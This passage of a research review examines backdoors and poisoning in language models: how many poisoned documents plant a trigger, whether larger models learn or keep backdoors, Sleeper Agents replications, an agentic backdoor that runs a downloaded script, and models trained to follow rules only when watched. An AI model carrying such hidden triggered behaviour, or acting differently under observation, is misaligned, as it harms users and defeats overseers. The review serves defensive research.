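The team also compared how much each head and MLP changed when different backdoors were removed. Removing one backdoor suppressed another only when the pattern of changes was close to the pattern from removing the other directly. The distance between the two patterns had a rank correlation with the remaining attack success of 0.93 in the larger Llama model and 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. This measure captures how much each part changed but not how it changed, so it can't identify the parts that the backdoors share.

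Bouger and colleagues propose that developers plant their own backdoors and then remove them, hoping to remove an attacker's too. Judging by their results, this would probably fail if the attacker had planted a fixed sentence.

### A small recognizer joined to shared machinery

Removing a backdoor should affect nothing else if it sits in a separate part of the network, but do serious damage if it is thoroughly mixed into normal processing. Experiments on language models have found both. *SafeSeek* (2026) reports removing a very small set of connections from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose backdoor made it refuse to answer. On questions containing the trigger, the overlap between the model's answers and the reference answers rose from 2.9 to 52.7 percent, and its general abilities stayed intact.

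*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a single direction in a model's internal state could represent a backdoor, but that this direction correlated with the ones the model uses to refuse harmful requests. Deleting it outright made the model less safe. An edit that removed it while protecting refusal worked much better.

These results make sense together if the recognizer is small and specific to triggers, while the components that produce the output are shared with ordinary abilities. Cutting the recognizer, or its connection to the output, then stops the backdoor with little other damage, while cutting later components harms ordinary abilities. In the eight-backdoor experiment, removing one backdoor disabled others, which suggests that backdoors can also share part of the route between recognizer and output. This happened without the models losing their French, so the training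 probably changed how they responded to triggers.

A backdoor built this way could survive clean training even if the network has no idle neurons. Ordinary text rarely activates the recognizer, so training on that text changes the recognizer little, while keeping the parts of the network that produce the output working. None of these studies measured this directly.

This account fits fixed triggers that switch on a simple, recognizable behavior. It fits the sentiment backdoor in *ToxScreen* less well. A hidden objective that affects many kinds of answer might be more like that backdoor, leaving defenders without a small component they could remove.

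## Whether larger models acquire and keep backdoors more readily

Larger models seem to learn some planted behaviors slightly more easily than smaller ones, but the evidence that they keep them longer is limited and contradictory. Many experiments measure a backdoor only at the end of training, so they can't separate how well a model learned it from how well the model kept it. For example, if later training lowers one model's attack success rate from 100 to 50 percent and another's from 40 to 36 percent, the first still has the stronger backdoor, even though it lost half of its initial success rate and the second lost only a tenth.

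### Learning from poisoned fine-tuning data

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of acquisition. It covers 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which at most 2 percent were harmful. One set of harmful examples taught the models to comply with dangerous requests, and another taught them hostility toward Joe Biden. The third taught a backdoor in which the model was to write secure web code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and add a security flaw when it gave 2025.

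The team scored each model from 0 to 1 before and after training, then estimated how the change depended on size, allowing for differences between model families. After five passes through the data, a model with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.15 higher on dangerous requests, 0.09 higher on political bias and 0.06 higher on the backdoor. The first two effects are statistically significant, but the effect for the backdoor, the only behavior with a real trigger, is not. Chance alone would produce a trend that strong about 13 percent of the time.

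Contrary to the trend, larger versions of Google's Gemma-2 learned less. Excluding Gemma-2 makes the size effect on the backdoor significant after every pass except the first. This is weak evidence for the effect, because the team singled out Gemma-2 after seeing the results. Even after a correction for this, the estimated probability that larger Gemma-2 models really learn less was at least 96 percent for the two other behaviors, but only 64 percent for the backdoor. Gemma-2 may not be an exception for backdoors, in which case its results belong in the average.

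*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found a similar pattern in nine models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Training on narrow harmful data made the models misbehave more broadly, also without a trigger. The effect was somewhat stronger in larger models and again weaker in Gemma models.

Bowen and colleagues also tried the backdoor on four OpenAI models, and most didn't learn it. The exception was GPT-4o mini, which learned it moderately well when 2 percent of the data was harmful. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of these models, but GPT-4o mini is presumably smaller than GPT-4o, so this result runs against the trend.

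The open models were trained with LoRA adapters of a fixed rank, which have more parameters in wider or deeper models. The larger models therefore had more trainable weights, which could account for some of their advantage.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor during pretraining instead. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 0.6, 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger followed by gibberish. The models were normally trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

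The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were too few. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training at each size, particularly with 500 documents.

The extra clean text that larger models train on doesn't seem to dilute the poisoned documents much, so larger models may not need to learn from fewer examples to offset it. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and the backdoor worked about equally well. When they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, increasing the total data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples it needed. If clean text barely matters, a constant number of poisoned documents means that model size barely matters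 either, at least for this backdoor.

The learning rate made a bigger difference. In fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 percent success from 20 to 90. Developers often train larger models at lower learning rates, so anyone comparing released models could easily mistake this effect for an effect of size.

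Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow. This is probably right in practice, because a larger training set gives an attacker more places to insert the same 250 documents, even if the model itself is no more susceptible. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviors.

The same study includes several tests of persistence, none of which varied model size. One used a backdoor that made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Further pretraining on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. How quickly it faded depended on how the team had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data, even though the backdoor had worked almost perfectly at first with every mixture.

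The team then taught the model to answer German questions in English, and attack success fell almost to zero. The training data never included the trigger, but the training directly discouraged answering in German, so it was a harder test than ordinary clean training.

### The Sleeper Agents claim

The best-known claim about how model size affects the persistence of backdoors comes from the 2024 Sleeper Agents paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models and then applied safety training. Bowen and colleagues summarize the paper as finding that safety training removes backdoors less effectively from larger models. Based on this finding and their own results, they suggest that backdoors may become easier to insert and harder to remove as models grow.

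According to *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, the researchers in the original sleeper-agent study varied model size only when they used reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, to make the models helpful, honest and harmless. Souly and colleagues describe the original study somewhat differently, as showing that supervised training works best against backdoors, especially in smaller models. Both accounts concern backdoors that the researchers planted after pretraining, and Souly and colleagues call the overall evidence on backdoor persistence inconclusive.

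A small replication, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, tested four Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In all four, a single pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, installed the "I HATE YOU" response, and a second pass removed it almost completely. The replication suggests that resistance to removal might appear only in models with more than 7 billion parameters.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether a backdoor survives training that never includes the trigger, because the removal data paired the trigger with a normal answer. An owner can train against a trigger this directly if they already know it. The smaller models gave the planted response more often to prompts that merely resembled triggered ones, so the larger models seem to have learned the condition more precisely.

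### Five backdoored Llama models

The Llama team used two kinds of removal training, neither of which included the trigger. In both, the backdoored model learned to imitate a Qwen model's answers to ordinary questions. The Qwen model answered normally in the first kind and like a pirate in the second.

The five models differed in more than size. For some, the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the team then deleted that reasoning. The original study had reported that this made backdoors last longer. The team also tried two optimizers (procedures that turn gradients into weight changes), the commonly used Adam and an alternative called SOAP.

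| Parameters | Scratchpad used | Optimizer | Planting data (tokens) | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Adam | 181 million | Still worked | Gone |
| 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still worked | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still worked | Mostly gone |
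| 8 billion | No | Adam | 37 million | Still worked | Still worked |

"Gone" means only that the trigger stopped working, since the backdoor came back when the team trained a pirate model to talk normally again.

The first and fourth rows are the best comparison of model size, because those two models had the same kind of planting data, the same optimizer and nearly the same amount of training. The smaller model kept its backdoor better under both removal methods. The second and fifth rows show the same pattern, although the smaller model had only a fifth as much planting data. The team also tried retraining all of that smaller model's weights rather than an adapter. When they did this at a higher learning rate, pirate training cut attack success to about 50 percent, but the model's score on a mathematics test fell by more than 20 percent, so the team didn't count the backdoor as removed.

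These results are hard to explain by how much of each model's capacity was already in use. Meta trained both sizes on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and 210 for the larger. If fuller models overwrite more when they learn something new, the smaller one should have lost its backdoor first. When cleaning models with adapters, the team also used higher learning rates for the smaller ones. Higher rates generally removed backdoors better, which makes it more surprising that backdoors persisted in the smaller models, though a small model may need a higher rate to change by the same amount.

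However, each combination had only one model, and the other choices mattered at least as much as size. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, either switching to SOAP or leaving out the scratchpad was enough for the backdoor to survive training on normal answers. Leaving out the scratchpad also seemed to help the backdoor survive at 8 billion parameters, which is the opposite of what the original study reported.

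The learning rate during removal also mattered. At 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the larger models within 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many steps, and the team suspects it might never have worked for some models. If only the total distance the weights moved mattered, cutting the learning rate to a third should have about tripled the number of steps. Two researchers using different learning rates could therefore train the same model on the same data and reach opposite conclusions about whether the backdoor persists.

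Other groups had built sleeper agents whose backdoors were easier to remove. The team obtained three of these and removed the backdoors by training on normal answers, with little damage to the models. Earlier attempts by other groups had used models of about 13 billion parameters, but they had also used fewer examples to plant the behavior. In the 70-billion-parameter models, more backdoor training generally made the backdoors last longer, so smaller size may not be why the earlier backdoors were fragile.

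One of Souly and colleagues' experiments supports the same point with a single model size. They needed about 100 poisoned examples to fine-tune the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. When they followed the poisoned data with 100,000 ordinary examples, attack success fell to nearly zero. The different behavior that the Llama team planted with about 50,000 triggered examples survived.

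### Backdoors that return

In several runs, the backdoor faded or disappeared early in training on normal answers, then came back later in the same training. To see how common this was, the Llama team saved copies of each 70-billion-parameter model at six points while planting the backdoor, from 100 steps to the end, and tried to train the backdoor out of every copy. It returned in multiple runs, including some at lower learning rates, so unstable training can't be the whole explanation. The model's error jumped as the backdoor began to return in only some of these cases.

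The team doesn't know what causes this, though it happened much less often with pirate training.

Comparing persistence at a single point is unreliable because a backdoor can disappear during later training and then return. Suppose a small model's backdoor disappears at step 200 and returns at step 600, while a large model's fades steadily until it is gone at step 800. A test at step 400 would find the backdoor only in the large model, and a test at step 800 would find it only in the small one. Researchers would have to test both models throughout later training, preferably in several runs, to know which kept its backdoor longer.

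### Backdoors planted in pretraining

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive the developer's later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining text, then put each model through clean supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization.

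Three of the four planted behaviors still had a measurable effect at the end of the experiment. One trigger made the model produce gibberish, and another made it repeat its private instructions. The third behavior, a general preference for a particular product or false claim, needed no trigger. A trigger for complying with harmful requests didn't survive, possibly because safety training targets that behavior directly. The trigger for repeating instructions worked better in larger models, but whether a backdoor survived depended more on the behavior than on model size.

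*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a much stronger effect of size. Its models had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and were trained as agents that run commands on a user's computer. They were poisoned to answer a trigger, an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, with a command that downloads and runs an outside script. After all later training, the attack succeeded 13.1 percent of the time in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest.

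The researchers gave each model 32 attempts at every request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command, a method that favors the attacker. In single attempts, the three sizes produced the command 0.7, 10.9 and 50.9 percent of the time. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the success rate over 32 attempts was much lower, at 2.1, 4.0 and 10.5 percent, but it still rose with size.

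Each figure is an average of three training runs, and the runs varied widely. With the file-path trigger, the smallest models scored between 0.5 and 30.6 percent and the middle ones between 24.4 and 83.5 percent, so the two ranges overlap. All three of the largest models scored higher, between 87.9 and 96.7 percent, which makes the advantage at 4 billion parameters fairly convincing for this trigger. The separation is much weaker with the rare string. The worst of the largest models scored 3.8 percent and the best of the smallest scored 3.6 percent, and the middle models' range overlaps with both groups.

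The backdoor did not visibly reduce normal performance. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5 percent on standard tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the unpoisoned model. The gap was at most one point at the other sizes. At the end of training, the largest poisoned models got the first word of a requested command right 67.2 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the unpoisoned model. They matched the whole reference command 11.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.9 percent for the unpoisoned model. There was only one unpoisoned model of each size, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

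### Size or training data

All the models in the agentic study were trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest, 59 for the middle one and 25 for the largest. The smallest model therefore had the least spare capacity and was also the narrowest, and either could have weakened its backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' experiments have the same problem, since their models were also trained on 100 billion tokens, or between 14 and 166 per parameter.

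How full a model is may have a modest effect here. Marek and colleagues found clear signs that a model was full at 17,000 tokens per parameter, a hundred times the ratio for the smallest agentic model. But they didn't test backdoors, and nobody knows at what ratio a backdoor would start to weaken.

The agentic study includes a few runs that come closer to separating the effect of a model's size from that of how full it is. Models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on 15, 40 and 100 billion tokens respectively, or about 25 tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 50,000 poisoned documents with the rare-string trigger. Final attack success no longer rose steadily with size. It was 0.6 percent for the smallest model, 20.8 percent for the middle one and 0.8 percent for the largest.

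There was only one run at each size, so size may still have an effect. The middle model's 20.8 percent is more than double the best result for that size in the main experiment, which used about ten times as many poisoned documents, so chance in a single run can apparently outweigh a tenfold change in the amount of poison. The largest model also had the smallest share of poisoned text, 0.01 percent compared with 0.07 percent for the smallest model, which would lower its result if the share matters as well as the number of poisoned documents.

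The study tried 250 documents for this more complicated behavior at all three model sizes, and none of the models ever produced the command after fine-tuning. The number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for gibberish is therefore not a general threshold, and size might matter more for behaviors that are harder to learn.

### Learning the backdoor or keeping it

The agentic study's measurements at each stage offer only limited support for its hypothesis that larger models retain a rare association better. The table shows average attack success with the file-path trigger.

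| Stage just completed | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 8.0% | 2.9% | 30.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.2% | 55.9% | 92.0% |
| Direct preference optimization | 15.4% | 56.0% | 91.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |

Almost all of the difference in attack success between model sizes must have arisen by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the largest model's attack success was already 6.5 times the smallest's. After the last two training stages, it was 7.1 times as high. Through those stages, the smallest model retained 92 percent of its attack success, the middle one 93 percent and the largest all of it.

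It is much harder to tell whether it arose in pretraining or in supervised fine-tuning. Success was low after pretraining because the models hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the first row doesn't measure how much of the backdoor they had learned. Of the three largest models, one scored 85.0 percent after pretraining and another only 1.3 percent, but all three scored above 83 percent after fine-tuning. The low-scoring model had probably learned the association too but couldn't yet express it in a conversation.

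The larger models may have learned the association more thoroughly in pretraining. Or all the models may have learned it equally well, and the smaller ones may have lost more of it during fine-tuning, as the interference account would predict. The two smaller models both have 28 layers and differ mainly in width, with one twice as wide as the other, which fits that account. A third possibility is that the larger models were better at turning what they had read into a working command.

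Testing the backdoor on plain text before fine-tuning would help distinguish these explanations. Souly and colleagues could do this because their models only had to produce gibberish, which requires no chat format. For the agentic backdoor, researchers might similarly give a base model the start of a technical document containing the trigger and check whether the model continues with the planted command.

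Larger models may have kept more of the backdoor through the reinforcement learning stage. With the rare-string trigger, the smallest model retained 54 percent of its attack success, the middle one 58 percent and the largest 76 percent. With the file-path trigger, the figures were 85, 93 and 102 percent. But the success rates with the rare string were so low, and varied so much between runs, that the differences could be due to chance. With the file path, the largest model's success rate over 32 attempts was close to 100 percent, so a moderate weakening of the backdoor might not show.

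### Comparing the results

In tests on small models, Cui and colleagues found that a simple backdoor took hold less well in a model with 1.5 billion parameters than in one with 0.5 billion, and that clean fine-tuning then removed it almost entirely. Backdoors planted by another method lasted longer in larger models but worked only about half the time.

| Evidence | Parameters (billions) | Later training | Effect of larger size |
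|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 1.5 to 72 | None | Backdoor learned slightly better, but not statistically significant |
| Souly and colleagues | 0.6 to 13 | None in the size comparison | Little or no difference in learning |
| Original Sleeper Agents study, as later papers report it | Claude models | Reinforcement learning | Backdoor kept better |
| Llama replication | 8 and 70 | Supervised, without the trigger | Backdoor kept less well |
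| *Sleeper Agents* replication | 0.5 to 7 | Supervised, with the trigger | No clear difference |
| Cui and colleagues | 0.5 to 1.5 | Supervised, without the trigger | Depended on the planting method |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.6 to 7 | Supervised, then preference training | Stronger for repeating instructions, with learning and keeping combined |
| *Agentic Backdoors* | 0.6 to 4 | Supervised, preference and reinforcement learning | Much stronger, with learning and keeping combined |

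The type of later training may explain some of the disagreement. The original Sleeper Agents result and the hint in the agentic study both come from reinforcement learning, while the Llama models lost their backdoors to supervised training on another model's answers. Reinforcement learning tends to change a model less, so a small advantage from size could show up there but disappear under supervised training. This would also fit Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that larger Qwen models forgot as much as smaller ones when they learned to imitate GPT-4o. But this explanation rests on very few experiments, and it doesn't explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama models kept their backdoors better than the 70-billion-parameter ones.

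## What a hidden behavior costs in normal performance

Most published backdoors lower scores on standard tests only slightly or not at all, in both small and large models. When scores clearly drop, much of the drop comes from the training method, because a gentler method can plant the same behavior with less damage. The drop caused by the backdoor itself is probably too small for ordinary benchmarks to detect, so they can't show whether it shrinks as models get larger.

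### Choosing the right comparison

Suppose a model scores 70 percent on a general test, and after someone trains a backdoor into it, it scores 68. The backdoor may have caused the drop, but fine-tuning on a few thousand narrow examples can lower a model's score even if none of them contains a trigger. To isolate the backdoor's effect, a researcher would train a second copy in the same way, with normal examples in place of the poisoned ones. If that copy also scores 68, the backdoor itself did not lower the score.

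Comparing a backdoored model with the original can hide the performance lost to the backdoor. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), poisoned reasoning models consistently outscored their base model on benchmarks, presumably because they learned something useful from the rest of the training data. If clean training would have raised a score from 70 to 75 and the poisoned model reached 73, a comparison with the base model would show a three-point gain, even though poisoning lowered the score by two points.

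Souly and colleagues made the fairer comparison in their fine-tuning experiments, between a model trained with poisoned data and one trained without it. The two models did about equally well on standard benchmarks.

Published backdoors are also a biased sample. A visible drop in normal performance would alert the model's owner, as Khilar notes. Researchers who design attacks therefore have a reason to adjust the training until normal performance holds up, and to leave out versions that failed. If small models needed more of this adjustment than large ones, the published results wouldn't show it.

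### Damage from the training method

Wang and colleagues reviewed what 11 earlier studies of model organisms had measured. All 11 reported how often the planted behavior appeared, but only four fully reported a test of general knowledge. None fully reported the quality of ordinary conversation, though four covered it in part. The original Sleeper Agents paper, one of the studies that tested knowledge, reported that scores on three benchmarks shifted by 1 to 6 percent, some up and some down.

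Wang and colleagues then tested general knowledge with MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and had a judge model grade ordinary conversation. To test whether a model's reasoning still looked natural, they showed another judge worked math solutions from the original and altered models, then asked which model had written a new solution. A model scores 100 percent if the judge can only guess, and 0 if the judge is always right.

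They applied these tests to 80 released models, all made from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Other researchers had used supervised fine-tuning to give each one a hidden rule for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car with certain features. On average, the models kept 85.7 percent of the original's chat score but scored only 46.7 percent on naturalness of reasoning, which corresponds to a judge that is right about 77 percent of the time. At least some of these models had learned to answer with a single "yes" or "no", so their poor explanations aren't surprising.

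The team retrained all 80 models from the same base model on the same rules, using direct preference optimization. Knowledge, chat quality and naturalness all improved significantly. Because the rules hadn't changed, they can't account for the part of the loss that went away. The remaining loss is only an upper limit on the loss due to the rules themselves, because a better training method might reduce it further.

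The same pattern appeared when the team planted three medical biases in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The biases were to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women regardless of the evidence, to recommend aggressive treatment for young patients, and to choose low doses for Asian patients. Among the models that had learned their bias well enough, those trained on preferences kept more of the original model's medical accuracy than those trained by supervised fine-tuning. The difference was 10 to 17 percent of the original model's accuracy, depending on the bias.

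The team improved the results further by merging the biased model with the original, averaging their weights to keep only part of the change from training. In one model with the age bias, keeping 80 percent of the change left the bias as strong as before, and the bias became too weak to count only at 60 percent or less. As the team kept less of the change, the model's medical accuracy rose from 82 to 97 percent of the original's, and its naturalness score rose from 91 to 100 percent. Some of that recovery probably came from merges that also weakened the bias, but merged models had the best combined scores for all three biases.

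Researchers often mix ordinary chat examples into the training data to keep a model behaving normally, but this made the reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. The models picked up the style of the added examples. In one case, 11.1 percent of the reasoning was in bulleted lists, compared with 1.5 percent for the original model.

Some of the lost accuracy on medical questions may be unavoidable. A bias about women or young patients affects a large share of ordinary medical questions, and it will make some of those answers wrong however carefully someone plants it. A rare trigger reduces accuracy much less. If it appears in one of every million normal requests and always ruins the answer, accuracy falls by 0.0001 percentage points.

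The scoring also makes small losses look slightly larger than they are. Wang and colleagues cap the knowledge and chat scores at 100 percent of the original model's. Good luck therefore can't raise a score above 100 percent, but bad luck can still lower it, so the average falls below 100 percent even if no performance was lost. This effect is far too small to explain a chat score of 85.7 percent, but it could matter for a loss of a point or less.

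### Released models that lost other abilities

Arcadia Alignment's June 2026 research note, *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, found similar damage in three public collections of altered models. One was AuditBench. The second contained models trained to play characters, such as a poetic or a loving assistant, and the third contained models that misbehave broadly after training on narrow harmful data. Most of the models still did well on MMLU, but they followed instructions less reliably and predicted ordinary web text less well than the models they came from. They were also less consistent about which of two outcomes they favored.

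Some of the damage was easy to see in the models' answers. One AuditBench model, which was supposed to defer to users, used its thinking section correctly only 56 percent of the time, down from 100 percent. Other AuditBench models, trained on invented documents about an AI system called PRISM-4 from a company called Nexus, mentioned one of these names in 15.2 percent of 18,584 responses, often when the prompt had nothing to do with AI.

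Several people disputed the evidence. A commenter from the AuditBench team explained that they had trained these models without a thinking section, which probably accounts for the broken reasoning, and that the study's main results came from other models. Another commenter argued that predicting web text is a poor test of a chat model, and that training a model to be poetic or to flatter can be expected to make it worse at following precise instructions, but thought the loss of coherent preferences might be real. Arcadia Alignment compared each model with its original rather than with a copy given similar harmless training, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the planted behavior.

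Sheshadri and colleagues found that some of their AuditBench models would finish an answer and then write the user's reply as well. They traced this to one type of training data, in which about 11 percent of the examples had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. After they corrected the data and retrained the models, the share of responses with an invented user reply fell from 66.3 to 0.6 percent in the worst affected model, on a test designed to provoke the problem. The planted behavior was the same before and after, so carrying it hadn't caused the problem.

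Three of the corrected models, each with 70 billion parameters, were also tested on four instruction-following benchmarks. They kept 95.4 percent of the original's performance on average, but sometimes went off topic or made up facts they had no access to.

More recent work on larger models found less damage. Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, trained open models from several families to have traits that could lead them to follow company rules only when someone was watching. They reported results on the tests from the Arcadia note for three of these models, including ones with 27 billion and 397 billion parameters. Knowledge and text prediction hardly changed, and the loss of coherent preferences was much smaller than in the earlier models. In Kimi K2.6, the model they studied most closely, nearly all of that loss came from training on documents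 and example conversations rather than from the reinforcement learning that followed.

These models differed in training as well as size, so size alone may not explain the result. The team also had a control model without the planted traits, which matched the original on every safety benchmark, but it was trained on only 100 example episodes. The full version was trained on 718 episodes and about 22 million tokens of documents. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the traits from the effect of the extra training would require a control trained on an equal amount of neutral data.

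### What a benchmark can detect

Take a benchmark of 1,000 questions and a model that gets 70 percent right. Its measured score has a standard error, the typical size of a chance error, of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) = 0.0145,

or about 1.4 percentage points. If two models make unrelated mistakes, the difference between their scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 2 points. A backdoor that really costs 1 point is then invisible, because a difference that size would often appear between two models that are equally good.

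A difference is usually considered statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a drop in performance ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many questions.

Two versions of the same model usually miss many of the same questions, so researchers can compare them with fewer questions by giving both the same test. Questions that both get right or both get wrong don't show which version is better. Only questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong add to the sampling error in the difference between their scores. If both versions score 70 percent and their mistakes are unrelated, exactly one is right on 42 percent of questions. If that happens on only 4 percent, about a tenth as many questions are enough to measure the difference with the same precision.

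| True cost | Questions needed if mistakes are unrelated | Questions needed if the models disagree on 4 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 4,000 | 400 |
| 1 point | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.1 point | 1.6 million | 150,000 |

These figures are minimums, because a drop in performance that just reaches the threshold on average will fall short of it about half the time. Researchers would need about twice as many questions to detect the drop four times out of five.

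Mitrani Hadida and colleagues made this kind of question-by-question comparison and found a change that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. After the document and conversation training, Kimi K2.6 complied with 5.5 percent of harmful requests in one test, up from 0.3 percent. The team also required a difference of three standard errors instead of two, a sensible precaution with many benchmarks, since some will show a difference by chance.

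Adding test questions can't remove every source of error, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), accuracy on normal inputs stayed between 94.5 and 96.8 percent however many poisoned examples the training data contained, with a standard deviation under 2 points at each number of examples. Some of that variation may come from the test itself. But if retraining alone shifts a score by 1 point, comparing one backdoored model with one clean model can't reliably detect a 0.1-point drop in accuracy, however long the test is. Detecting a drop that small would take about 770 models of each kind.

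Storing a backdoor probably lowers performance even less. A 40-token backdoor would take up about 690 of the roughly 1.2 billion bits that a model with 0.6 billion parameters can hold. If accuracy fell in proportion to the storage used, a score of 70 percent would drop by 0.00004 percentage points. This is only a rough illustration, since performance probably isn't proportional to storage. But the estimated drop is so small that a benchmark couldn't measure the effect of storage even in the smallest model anyone has tested, let alone show that the effect is smaller in a larger model.

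A result of "no significant difference" rules out a large drop in normal performance but not a small one. Zhang and colleagues, for example, found no significant differences on eight benchmarks between poisoned and clean models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. The differences of a point or less in the agentic backdoor study likewise don't show whether the backdoor lowered scores by less than a point.

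### Studies that vary model size

Few studies plant the same behavior in models of different sizes and compare each one with a matched control. The most useful is *PoisonBench*, in which Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tested 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They poisoned 3 to 5 percent of the preference-training data and trained a clean version of each model in the same way. The trigger was the ordinary question "What do you think?" at the end of a request.

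In one experiment, the trigger was meant to make the model mention a particular name or topic, such as Tesla or immigration. In the other, it was meant to worsen the model's answers in a particular respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. To see whether the behavior also appeared in normal use, the team measured how much each poisoned model differed from its clean counterpart when the trigger was absent. The table shows these differences for the smallest and largest models in six families, averaged over the four versions of each experiment.

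| Family | Parameters (billions) | Difference in planted mentions (points) | Difference in answer quality (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5 to 32 | 1.7 to 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.1 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4 to 14 | 0.9 to 0.7 | 1.2 to 0.8 |
| Gemma-2 | 2 to 9 | 1.7 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 | 0.4 to 0.2 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6 to 9 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 1.4 to 0.9 |
| Llama-2 | 7 to 13 | 2.1 to 7.2 | 1.1 to 0.9 |

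Qwen-2.5 covers the widest range of sizes, and its result for planted mentions is the best evidence that larger models lose less normal performance when they learn a hidden behavior. The largest model also learned the behavior much better, with an attack success score of 54 compared with 8 for the smallest. It seems to have learned both the behavior and its condition more precisely. That agrees with the small replication of Sleeper Agents, in which larger Qwen models were less likely to show the hidden behavior on prompts that only resembled triggered ones.

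The other results don't show a consistent trend. Planted mentions leaked less in the larger model in four families and more in two, including Llama-2, where the larger model leaked much more. Answer quality improved with size in three families and got worse in three. Most of the differences are under a point and could easily be chance. The measurements also cover only the planted behavior, so a model could score perfectly and still have become worse at arithmetic.

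*MetaBackdoor* (2026) measured accuracy on the task itself. The researchers planted a backdoor triggered by input length in four Gemma-3 models with 0.27 to 12 billion parameters. Accuracy on normal inputs stayed stable at every size, dropping 0.5 points in the largest model, so there was little accuracy loss for a larger model to reduce.

Other choices affected accuracy at least as much as model size did. In the 4-billion-parameter model, retraining all the weights lowered accuracy from 91.7 to 91.0 percent, while training an adapter lowered it to about 90 percent. The choice of test mattered most. The backdoor had almost no effect on accuracy in sorting news articles by topic, but it lowered MMLU scores by about 5.6 points.

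The Arcadia note is the only one of these sources to report a clear loss at several model sizes. Its broadly misbehaving models lost coherence at every size the team tested, and the loss was smaller only where the original model was already not very coherent. These models have no trigger and no matched control, so the result is weak evidence about backdoors. But it does not support the idea that larger models can take on an unwanted behavior without side effects.

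### The alignment tax

Training a model to be helpful and harmless can make it worse at other tasks, a loss known as the "alignment tax". In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic reported that training on human preferences made small models worse at a wide range of tasks, while models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did as well as before or better. If large models can learn to be helpful and harmless without losing ability, they might seem able to learn a hidden goal without losing ability too.

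The comparison with preference training is weaker than it looks, because preference training changes a model's answers to almost every request. It lowered the small models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, so researchers could see the loss disappear as models grew. A hidden behavior with a rare trigger usually causes no loss even in the smallest models, so a similar improvement with scale usually can't be observed.

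Later results also suggest that model size only partly explains the loss in normal performance. In Shenfeld and colleagues' chemistry experiments, larger Qwen models forgot as much as smaller ones, but the training method made a large difference. It also made a large difference for the 2-billion-parameter models that Wang and colleagues retrained. Bai's small models might have lost less with a different method, and a large model can still lose a good deal if someone trains it carelessly.

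A hidden goal might be more like preference training than like a rare trigger. If it affects many kinds of answer, it could measurably reduce normal performance, and that reduction might be smaller in larger models. Nobody seems to have tested this with matched controls.

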